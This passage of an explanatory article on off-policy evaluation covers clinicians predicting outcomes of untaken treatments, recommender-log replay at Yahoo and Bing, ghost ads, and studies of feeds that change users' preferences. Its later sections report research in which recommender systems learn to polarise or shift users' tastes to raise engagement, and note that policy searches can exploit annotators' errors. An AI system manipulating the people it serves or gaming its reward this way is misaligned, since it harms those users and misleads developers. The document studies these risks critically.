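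A second annotation from the same annotator may undo the benefit of the first. With these figures, Xiang and colleagues' formula for the remaining error implies that when the bias is 0.9, one annotation helps very slightly, but two make the estimate worse than none would. When the bias is 0.5, three annotations are best, and when it is 0.3, every further annotation helps.

A noisy annotator with little bias shows the opposite pattern. If the bias is 0.2 but Δ is 3, the first few annotations make the estimate less steady, and the hospital needs ten before they improve the estimate.

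Xiang and colleagues also wrote an algorithm that divides a budget among several annotators. In a simulated clinic with four invented annotators, it reduced the mean squared error by 20.58% compared with using no annotations. In a second test, where three language models predicted how long students would take to answer questions on an online tutoring system, it reduced the error by 10.77%. Buying whichever annotation offered the greatest immediate gain, or the greatest gain for its price, did almost as well. The better of these two rules reduced the error by 20.4% in the clinic and 10.6% in the tutoring test.

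These reductions are much smaller than the 83% reduction in root mean squared error that *APRIL* reports. Measured the same way, they are only about 11% and 6%. Xiang and colleagues assume that the log contains every action the new policy might take, so their estimator has less room to improve.

To use the threshold, a hospital has to know its annotators' bias. Xiang and colleagues estimated it in a pilot study, comparing 20 predictions from each annotator with 20 real outcomes for every combination of situation and action. With this estimate, the error reductions were slightly smaller, at 19.13% and 8.47%. But a hospital can run such a pilot only for doses that some patients have received. For a new dose, it would have to assume that its annotators are about as biased as they are for familiar ones.

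### What clinicians have done so far

Tang and Wiens simulated their annotators, and Xiang and colleagues left human annotations to future work. Clinicians have, however, helped with off-policy evaluation by checking logged data. *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions* (2020) describes a program that picks out the records whose removal would change an estimate most, so that clinicians can check them for errors and atypical cases. Practising clinicians tried this on intensive-care records of patients with low blood pressure. They were checking treatments that patients had received, so they could identify bad records but not supply missing ones.

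Clinicians have judged untaken treatments on a large scale, though not to evaluate a policy. In *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025) studied how many patients might have recovered if doctors had continued life support. They asked 38 international experts about 1,431 patients who had died after doctors withdrew life support, or from organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Three or four experts reviewed each case together by video, then independently estimated the chance that the patient would have woken up and left hospital alive.

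In 47.9% of cases, the experts disagreed about whether the chance was at least 1%, a threshold that clinicians had earlier identified as important. They disagreed about a 10% threshold in only about 13% of cases. A difference of a few percentage points could matter a great deal to a family deciding whether to continue life support, though it would hardly matter in an average over many patients on potassium.

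Some of the differences may reflect bias. Experts from the hospital that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than experts from elsewhere. All the experts knew that the patients had died, which may have made recovery seem less likely. Physicians in general have trouble judging the probability of clinical outcomes, according to considerable evidence cited in *Do physician outcome judgments and judgment biases contribute to inappropriate use*, the protocol for another study.

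*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the experts' estimates to train models that predict recovery. The data included 1,068 patients with known outcomes, 68% of whom had recovered, and 1,429 with only the experts' estimates. A model trained only on the known outcomes differed from the experts by 41 percentage points on average. Training another model to match the experts closely reduced the difference to five points.

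That model became much less accurate for patients with known outcomes. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the actual outcome, rose from 0.116 to 0.407, which is worse than the 0.25 it would get by predicting 50% for everyone. The model still ranked these patients about as well as before, but it gave low probabilities of recovery even to many who had recovered. The experts' estimates were only part of the cause, because the researchers had also given known bad outcomes 32 times the normal weight in training.

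This result doesn't show that the experts were wrong. Patients taken off life support were probably sicker than the rest, and the model had only basic information, such as age and heart rhythm, to tell them apart. Nobody can find out how they would have done if life support had continued. According to Shen and colleagues, *Perils of Label Indeterminacy* (2025) had already shown that different reasonable ways of filling in such outcomes produce models that do about equally well on cases with known outcomes but make different predictions for the others.

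Potassium dosing would be a better first test of clinicians as annotators, because the result is a single number available within hours. Researchers could include some doses that patients had received, hide the measured potassium levels, and compare the clinicians' predictions with those levels. This would provide the estimate of bias needed to apply Xiang and colleagues' threshold. Elmer and colleagues did something similar when they included 30 patients who had recovered and concealed the outcomes.

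The time required of experts seems manageable for the smaller studies. Elmer and colleagues collected 4,381 estimates in 1,032 hours of experts' time, or about 14 minutes each. At that rate, the 100 annotations in the first potassium study would take about 24 hours and the 700 in *APRIL* about 165. A simple question about potassium should take less time than a review of brain scans. The 70,000 annotations for a complete sepsis log would take more than 16,000 hours at the same rate.

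### Annotators who never see the policy

A clinician who annotates a log can predict the result of each dose without knowing which one the new policy would choose, or even that there is a new policy. Tang and Wiens point out that this makes confirmation bias less likely than when experts judge whether a policy's recommendations look sensible. The clinician also never sees a description of the policy's choice, so persuasive wording can't influence the annotation, as it could when a rater has to read an assistant's proposal.

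This is harder to arrange when treatment takes many steps, because a perfect annotation then depends on what the new policy would do next. Researchers can keep the policy hidden from clinicians by asking them to assume usual care and correcting for the difference afterwards, but this loses some accuracy.

The choice of questions can also reveal the new policy. Xiang and colleagues' algorithm takes into account how often the policy would choose each action, because errors about the most frequently chosen actions matter most. A clinician who was repeatedly asked about 40 mEq might guess that the hospital had that dose in mind. Mixing in questions about other doses would hide this, but would add some annotations that contribute little to the estimate.

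When an assistant's action is an email to a landlord, an annotator has to read the email to predict the landlord's response, so the policy's choice of words could influence the prediction. The developer could instead ask annotators to predict the response to each of a few listed options, such as requesting another week or offering half the rent now. The policy could not influence those predictions, but they would miss any effect of the email's tone.

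Training can exploit annotators' mistakes even if the annotators never see the policy. Tang and Wiens evaluate existing policies, but a developer might search for the policy with the highest estimate. Suppose the log is missing 20 treatments that would each work for 70% of patients, and the annotators' estimates of those success rates have random errors with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. The highest of the 20 annotations will be about 89% on average, so the search will pick that treatment and overstate its success rate by about 19 points. If new clinicians judged only the chosen treatment, and their errors were independent of the earlier ones, their predictions would average 70%.

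## What do recommender logs say about items that were never shown?

A website can show random articles to some of its visitors at little risk and count the clicks, whereas a hospital can rarely give patients random doses to fill the gaps in its records and may have to ask experts to predict the missing outcomes. Yahoo and Microsoft have used logs of such clicks to predict how other versions of their systems would perform, and live tests agreed closely with the predictions. Nobody in these studies rated an item they hadn't been shown. The estimates came from people who saw the item, and a system can influence how those people react. Surveys can instead ask people about posts from outside their feed, although by then the feed may have changed what they like.

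### What one page view reveals

A recommender system chooses which articles, videos or posts a person sees. An ordinary log records what the system showed and how the person reacted. Counterfactual logging adds the other items the system could have shown, the probability of showing each one, and sometimes the item that another version of the system would have picked.

Suppose a news site has one prominent slot and four articles that could fill it. When a reader opens the page, the site stores this record:

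| Article | Chance of appearing | What happened | Would the new version pick it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election | 50% | Not shown | No |
| Football | 30% | Shown and clicked | No |
| Recipe | 20% | Not shown | Yes |
| Obituary | 0% | Not shown | No |

The reader clicked on the football article, but the record doesn't show whether she would have clicked on the recipe. It is useful only when combined with other records. If 100,000 similar readers visit the page, about 20,000 will see the recipe. These readers are chosen at random, so their click rate is a fair estimate for all 100,000. If 1,200 of them click, the new version's click rate should be about 6%.

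Collecting more of these records would not show how readers would respond to the obituary, because no reader saw it. If each reader saw only one recipe, the records also would not show how readers would respond to a month of them. A click shows that the headline attracted someone, but that person may have regretted reading the article.

Logs can mislead when items aren't shown at random. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012) gives an example from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. People clicked on the second advertisement on a results page 7.5% of the time when Bing predicted that the top one would be popular and 6.2% of the time otherwise, so a popular advertisement seemed to help the one below it. But when the pages were split by the predicted popularity of the second advertisement, it did worse below a popular one in both groups (4.8% against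 5.1%, and 15.6% against 18.1%). The most likely explanation is that people searching for something to buy click on more advertisements of every kind. The second comparison isn't fully reliable either, because some other unrecorded cause might reverse it again.

### Replaying Yahoo's front page

In 2009, Yahoo's front page featured one news story at a time, from a pool of about 20 that editors refreshed every hour. For ten days in November, Yahoo picked the story at random for some visitors, which produced about 40 million records. Li, Chu and colleagues used these records in *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) to test other ways of picking stories. They expanded on a method that *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (2010) had introduced more briefly.

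A program goes through the log in order and runs the new system to find which story it would have picked for each visitor. If the visitor saw that story, the program keeps the record and counts any click. Otherwise it discards the record. With 20 equally likely stories, the program keeps about one record in 20, or two million of the 40 million. The kept records are a random sample of visits, so their click rate is, on average, the rate the new system would get. The same method can test systems that learn from clicks, because the program passes on only the kept records, which contain only what the system would have seen in real use.

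Li and colleagues compared the results with live traffic from another group of visitors, to whom Yahoo was showing whichever story had the highest estimated click rate. The replayed log closely predicted that group's clicks, for individual stories and for each day overall.

Systems that learn were harder to check, because Yahoo sometimes forced a particular story into the slot without recording that it had. The researchers divided each system's replayed click rate by its live click rate and checked whether the ratio was the same across systems. The ratios for two simple systems rose and fell together almost one for one over 16 days, with a slope of 1.019. For one of these and a more personalised system, the slope over 18 days was 1.113. The replay was therefore a good guide to which system was better, even when Yahoo's unrecorded choices made the exact click rates unreliable.

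Visits are not really independent, so the researchers had to count consecutive views of the same story as a single visit. Live visitors often saw the same winning story repeatedly, and people probably become less likely to click on a story they have already ignored. Visitors who got random stories usually saw a different one each time. The adjustment removed this difference, but no such adjustment would reveal how months of celebrity news might change a reader's interests, because the random log contains no readers who had that experience.

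### Changing the threshold for advertisements

Replaying a log discards most of it. Bottou and colleagues instead kept every page and reweighted the pages by importance sampling to estimate what would happen if Bing changed the score an advertisement needs to appear above the search results. On part of Bing's traffic, they multiplied this threshold by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74, and collected 22 million pages over five weeks.

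From these pages, they estimated the number of prominent advertisements, clicks and revenue per page at higher and lower thresholds. On a second slice of traffic, Bing actually lowered the threshold by about 18%, and the results closely matched the estimates. The randomness slightly increased the number of prominent advertisements but made no significant difference to clicks or revenue.

The estimates became much less certain for thresholds outside the range that Bing had tried. Bottou and colleagues report this uncertainty separately from the uncertainty due to having too few pages, because the remedies differ. More data of the same kind helps if there are too few pages, but if the log doesn't cover a threshold, Bing has to vary the threshold more widely.

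The researchers deliberately asked how Bing would have performed "without incurring user or advertiser reactions", so they assigned individual page views to the experiment rather than people. Someone who searched ten times might see both normal and altered pages, and would have little chance to get used to the altered ones. But they also warn that too many irrelevant ads can teach people to ignore ads or drive people to other websites. They offer a separate method for estimating the long-term effects of small changes, but the close match with live traffic is evidence only about immediate reactions.

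### Ghost ads

An advertiser can test whether an advertisement works by hiding it from a random control group. But most people in either group would never have come across it anyway. Suppose 3% would have, and seeing it raises the share who buy something from 1% to 1.11%. The purchase rates of the two full groups then differ by only 0.0033 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary variation in sales.

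Advertisers used to solve this by showing the control group a charity's advertisement in the same places. But modern platforms show each advertisement to the people most likely to respond to it. In *Ghost Ads*, Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer (2016) imagine a campaign for expensive shoes with a sea turtle charity's advertisement as the control. The platform would show the shoe advertisement to people interested in fashion and the charity's to people interested in nature, so comparing what the two groups bought would reveal little about the shoe advertisement's effect.

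With ghost ads, the platform works out when it would have shown the shoe ad to someone in the control group, records this in the log and shows whatever it would otherwise have chosen. In the version Google used, a simulated auction first predicts, for people in both groups, whether the shoe ad would win the space. The platform then runs the real auction, leaving out the shoe ad for people in the control group. The researchers compare only people for whom the simulation predicted at least once that the ad would win.

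Johnson and colleagues tested this with an online sports retailer that advertised to people who had already looked at its products. The campaign increased site visits by 17% and purchases by 11%. The same researchers then analysed 432 experiments in *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (2017) and found median increases of 17% in site visits and 8% in conversions, such as purchases.

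The log records who would have seen the shoe advertisement, but not who would have clicked on it. After the first advertisement, a platform may show more to people who clicked, but it can't do this with ghost ads because nobody can click on an advertisement they never saw. Johnson and colleagues can still measure the campaign's overall effect, because they need only the first predicted advertisement to decide whom to compare.

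A ghost ad is an unexecuted action, but nobody rates it. Researchers use the log entry only to determine whom to compare, and the comparison measures how much the advertisement influenced people. It can't distinguish an 11% rise in purchases from a campaign that reminded people to replace worn-out boots from the same rise from one that talked them into buying boots they didn't need.

### Whose reactions do the logs contain?

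Replay and reweighting also depend on the reactions of people who saw the item. If misleading headlines attract clicks, an accurate method will predict more clicks for a system that shows more of them. A developer who chose the system with the most predicted clicks would then be choosing misleading headlines. In decoupled approval, by contrast, people rate actions that the system didn't carry out.

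Milli, Carroll and others came closer to this by asking Twitter users what they wanted to see. In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023), they recruited 806 people and collected about 20 tweets for each. Ten were the tweets Twitter's algorithm would have put at the top of the person's feed, based on predictions of what they would engage with, such as by replying or sharing. The other ten were the most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. A browser extension covered the screen while it collected the tweets, so nobody saw them early. Participants then rated all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like them.

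Overall, people only slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets, by 0.06 standard deviations, and they liked its political tweets less than the recent ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's political tweets expressed much more anger, and its tweets left people feeling worse about their political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so a developer who looked only at usage would have concluded that people were happier with it.

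Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten tweets they most wanted to see. These tweets were less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's choices, mostly because fewer came from the other side and fewer attacked the reader's own side. But attacks on the other side were about as common as in the algorithm's feed. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced this hostility without showing people more from their own side.

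The wording of the tweets could still sway the participants. They chose from only about 20 tweets, half of which the algorithm had selected for engagement. The algorithm also influenced the recent tweets, because people tend to follow accounts it has already shown them. The study therefore shows that people's stated preferences can differ from their clicks, but it does not show what they would have wanted if they had never used Twitter's algorithm.

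### When the feed changes the person

Facebook (2021) described a theoretical model in which users come to like recommendations a little more if they match their tastes, and a little less if they don't. A recommender that responds to these changes can then reinforce them. Carroll and colleagues model this problem formally by extending the usual Markov decision process with a variable θ for the person's state of mind, which includes their preferences, beliefs and emotions. An action's reward, R_θ(s, a, s′), depends on θ, and the action can change θ.

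In one of their examples, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He dislikes them at first and rates the first one −100, but seeing it makes him a believer, and he rates each later one 100. Three recommendations therefore total −100 + 100 + 100 = 100. A system that maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans at least three steps ahead, even though every rating is sincere and nobody has altered the record.

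Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, tested whether a learning algorithm would discover such a strategy by itself. Their system recommended 30 political articles in a row to a simulated user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially had a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on a centrist or right-wing one. The researchers assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan, as some studies of social media have found. Each right-wing article therefore made left-wing users more likely to click on left-wing articles later.

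The algorithm learned to use the first quarter of the session to identify which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks, and in the second half it mostly showed articles from the user's own side. It didn't do this to centrist users, whom it had no way to polarise.

A rough calculation shows why the strategy gets more clicks overall. Suppose each right-wing article raises the chance of a click on later left-wing articles by five percentage points. Showing one instead of a left-wing article loses 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 clicks on average. It gains 0.05 clicks for every left-wing article that follows, so total clicks increase if more than six follow.

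The researchers built the polarising effect into their simulation, so the experiment shows that an algorithm can learn to exploit such an effect, not that real feeds do. Polarising users earned only about as many clicks as a simpler strategy, which tried sources at random for ten articles and then kept to the most successful one. Yet the algorithm learned to polarise users every time the researchers retrained it.

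Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that several existing defences against reward tampering don't work here, because the system has changed the person who clicks rather than how it counts clicks. It also can't ignore that person's tastes, because it needs them to make good recommendations. One remaining option is to record a user's preferences early and reward the system according to those, but a user who later became interested in politics would then keep getting recommendations based on their old interests.

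### Engagement judged by three sets of preferences

A user's judgment of a recommender can depend heavily on whether they make it before or after their preferences shift. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users who gradually came to prefer what they expected to be offered. Users with particular preferences were also more predictable, which made them easier to keep engaged.

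The researchers scored each recommender's choices by the preferences users had at each step, by their original preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations. The researchers called this last set "natural" preferences.

| What the recommender maximised | Current preferences | Original preferences | "Natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate engagement | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
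| Long-term engagement | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term total of all three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The recommender that maximised long-term engagement scored best when judged by the users whose preferences it had changed, and worst on the other two measures. The recommender that considered only immediate engagement reduced the problem but didn't remove it, because its recommendations also shifted users' preferences. The third recommender produced somewhat less engagement but scored much higher on the other two measures.

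A real company can't look up its users' original preferences, so the researchers trained a model to infer preferences from past recommendations and choices. Its estimates could be far off. For example, it gave the second recommender 1.28 for original preferences instead of −0.08, though it still ranked that recommender below the third. The method also relies on an assumption about how people's choices reflect their preferences. The researchers tested it only on simulated users, in a setting they had designed to reward manipulation.

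### Can a rater judge unshown items independently of the feed?

Suppose a developer asks Bob to rate a conspiracy video that he has never seen. The video can't have influenced him yet, but earlier ones in his feed have made him like conspiracy videos, so he will rate it highly. Comparing his ratings of different videos would cancel out a general rise in his ratings, but not a stronger liking for one kind of video.

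Asking Bob again later may not help. Carroll and colleagues point out that if a system has locked in someone's preferences, that person may repeat them each time the developer collects new ratings. Keeping Bob's original ratings would avoid this, but would also ignore any good reasons he later had for changing his mind. Carroll and colleagues compare eight possible standards for judging a system that can change people, and find that each either permits influence people may not want or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious standard accepts a system only if every version of the person that could arise would prefer it to having no system, which in Bob's case rules out everything except leaving him alone.

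It is less clear how much feeds change people in practice. Milli and colleagues cite experiments on Facebook and Instagram that found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on political hostility, measured between two weeks and three months after the experiments began. Those results don't rule out slower changes or changes in non-political tastes.

A developer could look for such changes by giving some new users random recommendations for several months while others get the normal feed. Both groups would then rate the same posts, which neither had seen before. If the people with the normal feed gave higher ratings to the kinds of post it favours, the difference would show how much the feed had changed their standards. The users would have to be new, because anyone who had used the normal feed before could already have been influenced by it. The test would still miss changes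 that affect both groups, such as writers learning to produce whatever the algorithm promotes.
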